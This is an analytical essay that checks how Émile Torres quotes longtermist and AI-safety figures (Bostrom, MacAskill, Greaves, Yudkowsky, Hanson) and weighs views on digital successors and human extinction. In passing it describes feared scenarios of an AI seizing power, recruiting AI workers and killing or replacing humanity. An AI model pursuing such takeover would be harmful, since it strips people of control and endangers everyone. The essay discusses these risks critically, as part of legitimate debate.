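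*A Harmful Idea* reproduces much of Balwit's text with Torres's comments inserted. On this point, Torres gives several replies:

- The target is the view Bostrom articulates, not Bostrom himself, and Singer writes about "Bostrom's view" in the same way.
- The essay goes on to argue that total utilitarianism, on which more happy people are always better, is an integral part of this kind of longtermism.
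- Bostrom does not disown consequentialism in the papers concerned, and a person can be a consequentialist while denying it.

Torres also considers Balwit's job a conflict of interest. Her job is a reason to check her claims, but anyone can confirm that the missing words are in the paper.

Balwit is right about the sentence. Its opening words limit it to what one group's own theory implies, and without them it reads as a prescription for everybody. Bostrom keeps to this limit carefully. He gives a different answer for utilitarians who care mainly about existing people, and ends by noting that mixed ethical views "might or might not yield one of these bottom lines".

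Torres's first reply doesn't repair the omission. If the target is a view rather than its author, readers need to know which view it is, and the omitted phrase identifies it. The second reply is better because the essay later names total utilitarianism, which supplies some of the missing context. But readers still have to work out that Bostrom had attached the condition to the quoted sentence.

But Balwit is too generous in describing the paper as a mere exploration. Bostrom also writes that "Utilitarians are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste." He argues that the loss would be enormous on any view that adds up welfare across people and doesn't discount it over time, even if welfare includes noble character and meaningful relationships. He then relaxes both conditions somewhat. Bostrom is making a claim about what many people ought to value, which would have supported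 Torres's case better than the comparison with Singer. On a fair reading, Bostrom urges a wide audience to care about the lost lives, but tells only standard utilitarians to put existential risk above everything else.

The other Bostrom quotation that Balwit discusses has a similar flaw. Bostrom called a catastrophe from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, which suggests that for moral purposes we might view both kinds of catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered that this phrase does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking, unlike the concept of existential risk. That may well be true of Bostrom's priorities, but readers can't judge it without seeing the sentence. Torres used the quotation again in Truthdig in 2023, still without the sentence, and made "massacre" and "misstep" plural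 inside the quotation marks. The plurals are harmless, but they are a rare case of Torres changing the quoted words.

### MacAskill's AGI workers

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that we might develop AGI "that could replace human workers", including researchers. He says we could then increase the number of "people" doing research and development as easily as companies now scale up production of the latest iPhone. Torres quotes the passage in Salon and Truthdig. According to the Truthdig essay, MacAskill argues that we "should consider replacing human workers with digital workers" to keep the economy growing.

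The passage comes from a chapter about the danger of technological stagnation. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) reconstructs the argument. New discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. But people tend to have fewer children as countries get richer. If the population shrinks, MacAskill expects the world to become like a small country that has to produce all its own inventions. His example is Switzerland, which does plenty of research for its size but on its own could advance global technology only at "a glacial pace".

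MacAskill considers AGI as one of several ways out of stagnation. He calls biotechnology "another pathway to rebooting growth", and imagines cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities or engineering people to be better researchers. But he expects laws and social norms to prevent this, and thinks that "may well be for the best", partly because cloning could make it easier to lock in bad values. He also considers a new population boom. If neither the technology nor the boom arrives in time, he concludes, stagnation is likely.

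MacAskill is therefore listing things that could prevent stagnation, and his remarks on cloning show that including something doesn't mean he approves of it. The quoted sentences contain "might", "could" and "would allow", and the "should" is Torres's. MacAskill isn't entirely neutral about the list, since he considers stagnation dangerous and presumably wants to avoid it. But he also worries seriously about AGI. As Schliesser notes, MacAskill names AI in the same book as the key technology that could fix one set of values in place, for better or worse, for millions of years.

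The idea wasn't unique to longtermists, either. MacAskill relies on the economist Chad Jones, who built a model in which a declining population brings growth to a halt. Schliesser quotes Jones's caveat that automation and AI might produce enough ideas for living standards to keep rising anyway. Jones offered this as one way the model could fail to predict the future, which doesn't imply that he wants digital people to fill the universe.

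Schliesser makes an objection that seems stronger than Torres's. He complains that MacAskill barely considers educating much more of the world's population to Swiss standards, although that would produce many more researchers and directly benefit poor countries. Torres also worries that longtermists neglect the poor, but Schliesser's objection doesn't depend on speculation about digital workers.

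MacAskill's workers are AIs, not brain emulations, and he puts "people" in quotation marks, which leaves open whether they would be conscious. They matter for the research they produce, while the digital people in Bostrom's estimates matter because their lives go well. The quotation suggests that MacAskill is fairly relaxed about automating human jobs, and critics can reasonably object to that, but it is poor evidence that he wants a digital posthuman future.

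### The 10^45 figure

*A Harmful Idea* contrasts ordinary concern about leaving nuclear waste to our descendants with the belief that it is very important for 10^45 digital persons to exist in the Milky Way. Torres calls this "Greaves and MacAskill's number". The number does appear in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), which takes it from a report by Toby Newberry. It is the estimate for the largest of six scenarios, which assumes that civilization lasts 10^11 centuries with 10^34 lives in each.

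| Where civilization lives | Future lives, biological only | Future lives, with digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future beings at 10^24 or more, rather than using 10^45 as their estimate. They also test their argument against lower figures of 10^18 and 10^14.

Greaves and MacAskill's digital people needn't be emulations. They define digital sentience as "conscious artificial intelligence", while Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, refers more broadly to morally relevant successors who are "instantiated digitally, rather than biologically". But Torres is right that digital people can be included where a casual reader wouldn't expect them. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill say that "human" also covers any descendants of at least comparable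 moral status, even non-biological ones.

When Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI, they treat brain emulation as a danger. A dictator who wanted to rule forever might upload his own mind, or train an AI to share his goals and hand control to it. They also say that an AI that had seized power might want a large workforce to carry out its plans, and that nearly all the workers might be AIs. They argue that these workers' lives could matter morally. They want to prevent this future, and they don't discuss wages.

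To see how much depends on digital people, they compare buying malaria bednets, which they estimate saves 0.025 lives per $100, with several other ways of spending money. The table gives the expected benefit of $100 in lives or the equivalent value. The AI row covers safety research and policy work.

| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future beings | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
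| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

None of the three columns requires digital people. The 10^14 column leaves out both digital minds and space settlement. A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the Solar System is enough to reach 10^18 expected lives. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would contribute 10^32 expected lives, far more than the main estimate of 10^24.

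Without digital people or space travel, though, the argument depends heavily on AI. In the last column, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets and pandemic prevention does slightly worse, while work on AI does 4,000 times better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that a billion dollars would avert 1% of that risk. The billion dollars would then reduce the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. One hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of that budget, so it would reduce the risk by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 lives if 10^14 are at stake. A skeptic can reasonably dispute both assumptions, but neither depends on whether future people are digital.

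This weakens Torres's claim that longtermists work on AI safety for the sake of future digital people, though some may well do so. Of the causes in the table, AI safety depends least on digital people for its value, and it is still far better than bednets even if humanity never leaves Earth.

Torres could fairly reply that an argument may not need digital people and yet give them most of the weight once they are included. Suppose a longtermist is certain that biological humans would otherwise fill the Milky Way, producing 10^36 lives, and gives only a 0.01% chance to a digital scenario with 10^45 lives. The digital scenario contributes 10^41 expected lives, 100,000 times as many as the biological one. Greaves and MacAskill themselves observe that the largest scenario with any chance of happening tends to dominate such totals. Anyone who accepts this way of calculating and thinks digital minds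 are possible will find nearly all the expected value in a digital future.

That conclusion also depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who might exist. Torres says total utilitarianism underlies most of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, while Balwit replies that the paper later relaxes this assumption. Both are right, because Greaves and MacAskill use the theory for their main calculations, call it controversial, and argue in a later section that other plausible views lead to a similar conclusion.

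Digital people are important to many longtermists' calculations, but longtermism does not require them. Torres included them in the Salon definition, whereas Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the claim that nothing about our present actions matters more than their effects on the far future. A person could hold that view and still expect every future human to have a body.

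## Checking the quotations about AI successors

Most of the quotations in the 2025 Tech Policy Press essay support at least part of Torres's charge that much of Silicon Valley wants something else to replace our species. The main exception is the quotation from Yudkowsky, the only prominent AI safety advocate on the list, because Torres leaves out an important qualification he made.

### Two routes to replacement

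Torres begins with Thiel, who wants to change the human body beyond recognition but keep it biological. "Digital eugenicists", by contrast, want to do away with biology. They could do this by uploading themselves or by building AIs that exist independently of us, as ChatGPT already does. Torres took the phrase "digital eugenics" from a talk in which the physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent AI safety advocate, argued against building AGI.

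Because uploading might seem like a way to survive, Torres argues at some length that an upload would be a different person. If that is right, humans would die out and leave programs behind, but only if everybody uploaded.

Torres calls all these views "pro-extinctionist". To explain how people who hold them can also warn about human extinction, Torres separates two meanings of the word:

- Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out.
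- Final extinction happens if our species dies out without leaving any successors.

Every final extinction is therefore also a terminal one, but if posthumans outlive us, only terminal extinction has happened. Torres says digital eugenicists care only about final extinction and count posthumans as part of "humanity", so they can sincerely oppose "human extinction" while looking forward to the end of *Homo sapiens*.

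Torres makes the point about "humanity" more formally in a peer-reviewed paper that came out four days before the essay, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025). The paper doesn't use the terms "terminal" and "final". Torres writes that human extinction has occurred if there were examples of the type "humanity" at one time and none at some later time, so whether it has occurred depends on how that type is defined. Torres reports that Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, an AI that killed and replaced all of us would not cause human extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's broad definition of "human", whether it did would depend on whether the AI was our descendant and had at least our moral status.

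Torres is right that two people who agree we should avoid human extinction can mean quite different things by "human extinction". But someone who defines humanity broadly need not welcome every successor. Bostrom thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if unconscious machines replaced us, and Torres has quoted him on this elsewhere.

The two terms also don't specify how our species ends. A massacre and a gradual choice to have posthuman children could both lead to terminal but not final extinction. In the paper, Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and cites the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between a "killing-extinction" and a "dying-extinction". Torres uses neither distinction in the essay, although both matter a great deal for judging Yudkowsky.

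### Who recommends replacement

The clearest case is Shiller, whom Torres quotes as arguing that the resources that keep humans alive could be "more effectively spent on creating and sustaining artificial creatures", and that once this is so we should "engineer our extinction". The argument is conditional, but Shiller plainly recommends replacement if the condition is met. He also writes that we should choose artificial children over natural ones, which suggests that humans would die out by no longer having children rather than by being killed. Torres presents him only as a philosopher, so his argument is weak evidence for what people in Silicon Valley believe.

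Faggella's evidence comes from closer to the industry. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. By his own account, AI founders and researchers from all the top Western labs attended. The successor he recommends would certainly remove humans from power, though his definition doesn't require human extinction.

Guests on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, don't necessarily agree with him. The episode list includes an interview with Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" on the AGI race and another with Andrea Miotti on a "human-first" future.

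The evidence for Page's view is second-hand. In Torres's account, Page sees digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" for the cosmos and is almost sure that things will turn out well if nobody restrains digital minds. The wording is Tegmark's, from his summary in *Life 3.0* (2017) of a position Page had defended in conversation. In a New York Times account of an argument with Elon Musk, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete, with the best winning. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". These reports are good evidence that Page welcomes digital life and opposes restraining it, but weaker evidence that he wants humans to disappear, and merging with machines isn't the same as being replaced by a separate AI.

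Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, appears in Torres's earlier Truthdig essay, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (April 2025). Sutton both forecasts and recommends succession to AI, calling it inevitable and saying we should "embrace and prepare for it". He acknowledges that AI might displace us from existence.

### Who only forecasts it

The April essay also has fuller evidence about Altman. In 2018 he was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, and he told MIT Technology Review, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud". According to Torres, Altman expected the technology to be ready within his lifetime and signed up in case he died first. His forecast about his own brain and his backup plan suggest that he would like to be uploaded, but not that he thinks our species should be replaced.

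Musk's statements are forecasts too. He expects almost all intelligence to be digital eventually, and has posted that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. He also hopes that biological intelligence can serve as a backstop if AI proves brittle. Torres points out that Musk is building the technology he talks about, which is a fair reason to worry about him whatever he recommends.

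In April, Torres distinguished descriptive claims about what will happen from normative claims about what should happen. Torres thought nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepted the descriptive claim that the future will be digital, and that many also accepted the normative one. In the same piece, Torres used Bostrom to illustrate the belief that technological progress cannot be stopped, but Bostrom's sentence is conditional and begins "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". In the July essay, Torres no longer separates the two kinds of claim, and lists Altman beside Faggella as a digital eugenicist.

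When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length and then said yes. Torres reports the whole exchange, including the yes, but classes Thiel's views as pro-extinctionist because Thiel wants people to become something radically different.

| Person | Main connection with AI | Future described | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Philosopher | Successor AI | Recommends extinction if artificial creatures would make better use of resources |
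| Faggella | Market researcher and podcaster | Successor AI | Recommends handing over control |
| Sutton | AI researcher | Successor AI | Forecasts and recommends succession |
| Page | Co-founder of Google | Free digital minds; human-machine merger | Reportedly recommends both |
| Altman | Head of OpenAI | Single upload | Forecasts his own uploading |
| Musk | Founder of xAI | Almost entirely digital intelligence | Forecasts it |
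| Thiel | Investor | Immortal biological bodies | Recommends transformation; says humans should survive |
| Yudkowsky | AI safety advocate | Superintelligent or uploaded posthumans | Hopes for posthumans; would accept sacrificing humanity on a condition he thinks false |

Yudkowsky is the only person in the table who works mainly on AI safety. Most of the others build AI, invest in it or promote it. Jaron Lanier's remark about people who would like to wipe out humanity might also concern safety advocates, because he was answering a question about anxiety over human extinction. He said that he talks to "the people who believe that stuff" all the time, and that more and more of them would welcome our replacement. He may have meant people who worry about AI, or people who expect it to become very powerful.

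### Yudkowsky's trade-off

The remark about "god-like things" seems to come from a podcast interview, Faggella's *Eliezer Yudkowsky - Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, released on January 24, 2025. Yudkowsky said he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if the sacrifice of all humanity were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun.

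Yudkowsky also said that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with". Torres included this qualification in the April essay and in the October Truthdig essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but left it out of the July essay. There, Torres puts the remark straight after Page's view and introduces it with "Similarly", so a reader would reasonably suppose that Yudkowsky shares Page's enthusiasm. None of the three essays includes the question he was answering.

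Torres's paraphrases also loosen the condition. In April, Torres wrote that Yudkowsky would sacrifice our species if there were "some way" of creating such superintelligences, omitting his requirement that there be no other way to get them. In October, Torres wrote that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, but Yudkowsky had said "ultimately". "Happily" also fits poorly with calling the trade a sacrifice, which usually implies a sense of loss.

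Yudkowsky rejects both halves of the condition. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares quote Sutton and the newspaper account of Page, and disagree with both. They argue that sacrificing humanity is not the only way to get wonderful new minds, because humans or their descendants could live alongside them. They also think it is not a reliable way, because a superintelligence built with anything like present methods might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They expect it to leave the galaxies empty and lifeless. A companion page, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, addresses the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to care about others, or to value beauty and fairness.

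Yudkowsky therefore thinks humanity would be giving up everything for nothing. He still chose to answer the hypothetical as he did, and Torres is entitled to quote the answer. But anyone who uses it to show what Yudkowsky is working towards should include what he said next.

### The posthuman future in his other remarks

The October essay contains better evidence that Yudkowsky wants a digital future. Torres quotes him as saying that a happy future "looks like beings of light having lots of fun", living in a "computing fabric" powered by the Sun. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but he was worried that the replacement wouldn't be better. He has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman children were possible, comparing the choice to deliberately having a "very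 crippled child".

Torres is right to find the comparison offensive. If most parents eventually agreed with Yudkowsky, our species would slowly disappear without anyone being killed. He makes an exception for people already alive, saying he can see the case for letting them choose eternal youth without brain upgrades.

In Torres's most alarming quotation, Yudkowsky says that "maybe there's enough real sentiment in people" that you would clear the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park. Torres later repeats the line without the words about sentiment and says that Yudkowsky "callously suggests" it. In the longer passage, Yudkowsky has just mentioned taking the Sun apart, and the park seems to be a way of sparing the Earth out of affection. He doesn't say that anyone would be killed, but he also doesn't say what would happen to people who wanted to stay, and a critic could fairly press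 him on that.

Yudkowsky then says that "that was always the point", and attributes this view to everybody who has been involved for many years. This is the closest any quotation in these essays comes to the claim that AI safety advocates share a digital goal, and it comes from a founder of the field. Torres takes "that" to mean a future of posthumans in enormous virtual worlds. The quoted passage has gaps just before this sentence, so "that" could also mean a good transhumanist future in general. Either way, Yudkowsky is speaking for people who joined early. His word alone can't establish what they wanted, and it isn't evidence about the many people who began to worry about AI after ChatGPT appeared.

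Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding these hopes from their readers. Their book says that humanity could decide not to build superintelligence, and Torres had to go to a footnote in a 2024 report from their institute to find them saying that never building it would be tragic. But they also state their hopes on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, where they write, "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday". On another page of the site, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that both authors "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures". Torres has a point about readers who see only the book, but Yudkowsky and Soares have not kept these hopes secret.

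### Does a conditional willingness matter?

Torres can make a strong case without claiming that Yudkowsky is working to replace us. Anyone who would give up all of humanity for good enough successors, however reluctantly, considers our species replaceable in principle. Many people would refuse that trade for any successors, and they have good reason to object when someone influential would accept it. This view might also matter in practice one day. If researchers ever think they know how to build a safe superintelligence, someone will have to decide what it should keep safe, and a person who mainly wants splendid successors may accept a future that people who want humans to continue would reject.

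Yudkowsky's public campaign is hard to reconcile with this case. In Time in 2023, he warned that building superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances would most likely kill literally everyone. He and Soares now want governments to stop companies from building it, and Torres says they want this even at the risk of nuclear war. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity soon is unlikely to campaign for this. Sutton and Page, by contrast, want people to stop resisting that replacement.

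The campaign doesn't prove that Yudkowsky values our species for its own sake, because someone who cared only about the quality of our successors might campaign just as hard. By his own account, Yudkowsky spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible, until he realized that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, wouldn't happen automatically. The change he describes is in his view of what AI would do. If he became convinced that alignment was solved, he might well want to build AI again.

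Yudkowsky and Soares respond more directly to Torres's claim that "all indications" are that they care only about final extinction. In If Anyone Builds It, they write that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They say it matters both whether people now alive are killed and what happens afterwards, and they compare killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision to the behavior of a supervillain. These statements are hard to reconcile with Torres's claim. But valuing the people who make up a species is different from wanting the species to last forever, and Torres may be right that Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the latter.

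The table separates the cases that "terminal extinction" runs together.

| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Yudkowsky's stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and fills space with unconscious machines | Yes | Depends on whether such machines count as successors | Expects this if companies go ahead, and campaigns against it |
| Humans die so that happy superintelligences can exist | Yes | No | Would accept it only if no other way existed and this one was reliable |
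| People choose posthuman children until no humans are left | Yes | No | Seems comfortable with it |
| Humans or their descendants live alongside new minds | Not necessarily | No | Hopes for something like this |

The third row is awkward for Torres as well. In the peer-reviewed paper, Torres defends, with some qualifications, an "equivalence view", on which human extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short. If everyone freely decided not to have children, Torres writes, our species' disappearance "would not be bad at all". On a strict version of this view, it would also be hard to object to a voluntary and painless replacement of humans by posthumans. Torres has two other possible grounds for objecting to it: sympathy for "humanism", on which the loss of humanity would presumably matter in itself, and doubt that superintelligence could ever be controlled. The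 essays' complaint that Yudkowsky doesn't care about terminal extinction depends on one of these further reasons, since Torres doesn't think that terminal extinction is always bad.

Torres and Yudkowsky disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Both want work on superintelligence to stop now. Torres wants the ban to be permanent, while Yudkowsky and Soares would lift it once people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

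Torres has since introduced a label that suits Yudkowsky better. In a passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres places nearly all TESCREAL views on a spectrum. Pro-extinctionism, at one end, holds that our species should be replaced. "Extinction neutralism", at the other, holds that it doesn't much matter whether we survive once posthumans arrive. Shiller belongs at the pro-extinctionist end, while Yudkowsky's remarks about children and better organisms put him closer to extinction neutralism. The neutralist label is still a little unfair to him if the posthumans replaced us by killing people.

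### A digital future without brain emulation

In these later essays, the digital future no longer depends on brain emulation. Uploading is still one of two routes, but Faggella's successor, Sutton's AIs and Shiller's artificial creatures could all exist even if nobody scanned a brain. Torres's example of the second route is ChatGPT, which learned from human writing and isn't a copy of any particular mind. This change makes the accusation more relevant to what AI companies are building and lets Torres include Yudkowsky, who has long disagreed with Hanson about ems.

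The accusation therefore has less to do with the em economy. Biological humans survive in Hanson's scenario, so it doesn't involve even terminal extinction. If uploading proved impossible, Torres could no longer cite Altman or the Grimes song as evidence, but could still cite Shiller, Faggella and Sutton.

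## How Robin Hanson comes to represent longtermists

Torres's main articles don't mention Hanson's ems, but one of them, in Salon (2022), features Hanson prominently. To explain the community that longtermism came from, Torres looks at "several individuals who helped shape the worldview", first Bostrom, then Hanson, Beckstead and MacAskill.

Torres describes Bostrom as the "Father" of longtermism, Beckstead as the author of one of its founding texts and MacAskill as its "poster boy", but doesn't say what Hanson contributed. The profile doesn't quote Hanson on the value of future people either. It connects him to longtermism through the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed. Torres writes that the institute advocates "the longtermist worldview", and in the next paragraph introduces Hanson as one of its research associates, "alongside" MacAskill. Torres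 later introduces Beckstead and the philosopher Hilary Greaves the same way.

By the end of the article, Torres treats Hanson's ideas as a possible program for the whole movement. Torres asks readers to imagine a longtermist party in Congress voting for policies in line with Bostrom's vision of digital people, "Hanson's suggestion about underground bunkers populated with hunter-gatherers" or MacAskill's view on climate change. Torres also makes a weaker claim, that longtermists have provided "a welcoming home" for people who supported the men's rights movement, among other things. That claim requires only that longtermists were willing to associate with Hanson, whereas the imaginary party makes sense only if they would also vote for his ideas.

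### His ties to the movement

Hanson was a research associate at the institute until it closed in 2024, according to *Robin D. Hanson*, his official George Mason University biography. But his job was in Virginia, where he has taught economics at George Mason since 1999. The fourteen-author paper *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) lists Hanson under George Mason's economics department, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg under the institute.

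Torres was also one of the fourteen authors, which the Salon article doesn't mention. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a survey that ranks Torres sixth among the most prolific contributors to the existential risk literature. Judged by publications and co-authors, Torres would represent that field better than almost anybody else. Yet Torres now rejects much of what the field stands for, so ties like these don't prove what a person believes.

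Torres is right that Hanson has been involved in transhumanism since the 1990s and links to Bostrom's history of the movement as evidence. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* would have been better evidence, since it came out in 1994 in Extropy, the Extropians' magazine. Citing it would also have brought his economy of brain emulations into the profile.

Torres's figure for the 2016 grant, $290,345, is about 5% too high, which does not affect the argument. Open Philanthropy puts the total at $277,435, including $12,910 that it added in July 2017. Adding the $12,910 again gives exactly Torres's figure, so Torres or an earlier version of the grant page may have included it twice.

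The grant paid for a three-year study of a different scenario, not for *The Age of Em*. In that scenario, human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, and no single company or government controls it. Hanson planned to collect existing models of software's cost and productivity and use them to forecast how such an AI would affect society. He had first submitted the proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, to another funder, the Future of Life Institute, in May 2015. By then he had a 260-page draft of *The Age of Em*, and he wrote that nobody had intentionally funded his work on ems.

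Open Philanthropy counted *The Age of Em* in Hanson's favor, calling it a thoughtful analysis of what might happen if brain emulations were developed, though it didn't agree with all of the book's claims and predictions. It also didn't think the software scenario in Hanson's new project was necessarily the most likely one. Its main concern was that the scenario might later look very unlikely in a way that could have been foreseen. It funded the project anyway because it wanted people to analyze many scenarios. The grant therefore shows that a major effective altruist funder valued Hanson's way of thinking, not that it shared his conclusions.

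Torres could have made more of Hanson's ties to rationalists. Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers at Overcoming Bias in the late 2000s, before Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong. In 2013 Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their arguments about AI as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, has an entry on Hanson that lists interviews with him by the same institute, Open Philanthropy and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. These ties connect him to rationalism and effective altruism more directly than an Oxford title does. But the book is a debate, so it is evidence of disagreement as well as close association.

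### The hunter-gatherer refuges

The longest quotation in the profile comes from Hanson's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Torres quotes it accurately, hedges included. Hanson wrote that it "might make sense" to stock a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", and that "perhaps" such people could take turns there. Torres then calls this "Hanson's plan" to stuff contemporary hunter-gatherers into bunkers "with instructions to rebuild industrial civilization", and a highlighted line in the article calls it his "big plan".

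"Plan" is too strong a word for Hanson's suggestion about refuges. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a draft of the chapter, he gives the suggestion one paragraph near the end, proposes testing whether such refuges would work, and describes the whole analysis as "very crude and initial".

Hanson's case for refuges starts from the statistics of disasters. Deaths in wars roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 0.41, so doubling the death toll reduces the number of wars at least that deadly by only about a quarter. With an exponent of 1, the number would fall by half. If the pattern holds for the worst wars, most of the expected deaths come from rare events that kill a large part of humanity.

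Hanson then assumes that our species needs about 100 survivors living close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. In his illustrative model, the annual chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is one in 500,000, but the chance of one that leaves nobody is less than one in three million. In most of these disasters, then, a few people would survive, and a refuge could add enough survivors to reach 100.

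The small number of survivors is also why Hanson chooses hunter-gatherers. A hundred people can't run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and their books would mostly contain knowledge they couldn't use. People who already knew how to live by hunting, gathering and simple farming would have a better chance.

Hanson's stated priority is therefore survival, not industry. He writes that "on a cosmic scale it is a small matter" whether humanity takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand to return to its present level of development. He expects the survivors' descendants to take up farming and eventually industry again, as Torres says, but Torres added the instructions to rebuild.

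Torres's word "stuff" also suggests force, as does Mitchell and Chaudhury's charge of enslavement. Hanson replied that he meant to hire foragers and farmers, "compensating them as needed to gain their consent", and compared the idea to hiring an experienced guide for a long hike. Nothing in the chapter suggests force. Hanson's remark that the occupants would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" sounds more like a job requirement than a threat.

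Hanson's chapter doesn't mention consent or payment. He wrote about stocking a refuge with people "together with the tools they find useful", as if both were supplies. Torres points out that industrial civilization has already decimated hunter-gatherer populations, and a reader who knows that history has good reason to dislike the passage, even if Hanson only meant to hire volunteers.

Torres doesn't quote a passage in the same chapter that would have justified Hanson's place in the article better than the bunkers do, because it is much better evidence that he shares a central concern of longtermists. Hanson argues there that the destruction of humanity would be a great harm "above and beyond the number of humans killed", because it would prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom makes much the same argument. Hanson's argument has nothing to do with digital people, since the future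 generations he has in mind could descend from a hundred hunter-gatherers.

Hanson is an unreliable guide to what other longtermists think, even about recovering from a collapse. He writes that the natural resources we have already used up "would probably matter little" to the survivors, but MacAskill worries, in a passage Torres quotes later in the same article, that burning our fossil fuels could hinder the recovery.

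### The blog posts and the Holocaust remark

Torres also objects to several things Hanson wrote about sex. After a terrorist attack by a self-described incel, a man who resents being involuntarily celibate, Torres says Hanson "seemed to advocate" redistributing sex the way income is redistributed. Slate then asked whether he was the creepiest economist in America. Torres also mentions an earlier post, "Gentle Silent Rape", without describing its argument. These posts may well be reasons to think badly of Hanson, but they are about present-day people. They bear on the claim that longtermists gave him a welcoming home, but Torres doesn't discuss how other longtermists reacted to them, which would help in assessing that claim.

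The last item is a remark about the Holocaust, which Torres introduces as Hanson's "shocking assertion". Most of the words are Bryan Caplan's, from a 2009 debate between the two economists. A note in the article says that Caplan "quoted" the passage, but his opening statement, *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, puts only the words "the main problem" in quotation marks as Hanson's. In Caplan's account, Hanson had recently told him that the main problem with the Holocaust was that there weren't enough Nazis.

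Caplan then gave an example to attack Hanson's view that economists should recommend whatever is most efficient, as measured by what people are willing to pay. In the example, six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust to happen, while six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The Nazis' offers total $6 trillion and the Jews' $600 billion, so by that measure the Holocaust would produce a gain of $5.4 trillion. Caplan thought this result was so monstrous that it refuted the theory.

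Caplan reports in *Are Grotesque Hypotheticals Cheap Shots?* that when he pressed Hanson on this example and another about a cannibal who buys orphans, Hanson "bit both bullets". Hanson's main objection was that the examples weren't very relevant to actual policy. If Caplan's account is accurate, Torres is right that Hanson accepted something most people would find appalling. But Torres presents an opponent's illustration as Hanson's own assertion and leaves out what it was meant to illustrate. In the post that Torres links to, Caplan says he isn't trying to smear Hanson as a Nazi sympathizer.

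The example had caused trouble before. Later in 2009, Caplan complained on Econlib that the economist Brad DeLong had edited another blogger's summary of the debate so that both speakers seemed to accept slavery and genocide. Caplan added that all consequentialists endorse monstrous actions in weird hypotheticals, but that in his experience they are "almost always harmless".

The remark is also weak evidence about longtermism, because Hanson's standard of efficiency differs from the total welfare that Bostrom and others add up. When economists measure efficiency by willingness to pay, a dollar counts the same whether a rich or a poor person offers it, and people who don't exist yet can't offer anything. Future people count only if someone alive today will pay on their behalf, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* they make up nearly all of the total. Torres could fairly criticize both standards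 for allowing enough small gains to outweigh a terrible loss to a few people. Yudkowsky himself makes that point by comparing one person's torture with dust specks in a vast number of people's eyes.

### When one author can stand for a group

An author can reasonably represent a group if the group gave the author authority, funded the work, relies on it or agrees with it. But to attribute a goal to the group, a critic has to show that the group agrees with that goal. The author's authority, the group's funding and its reliance on the work are only indirect evidence of agreement.

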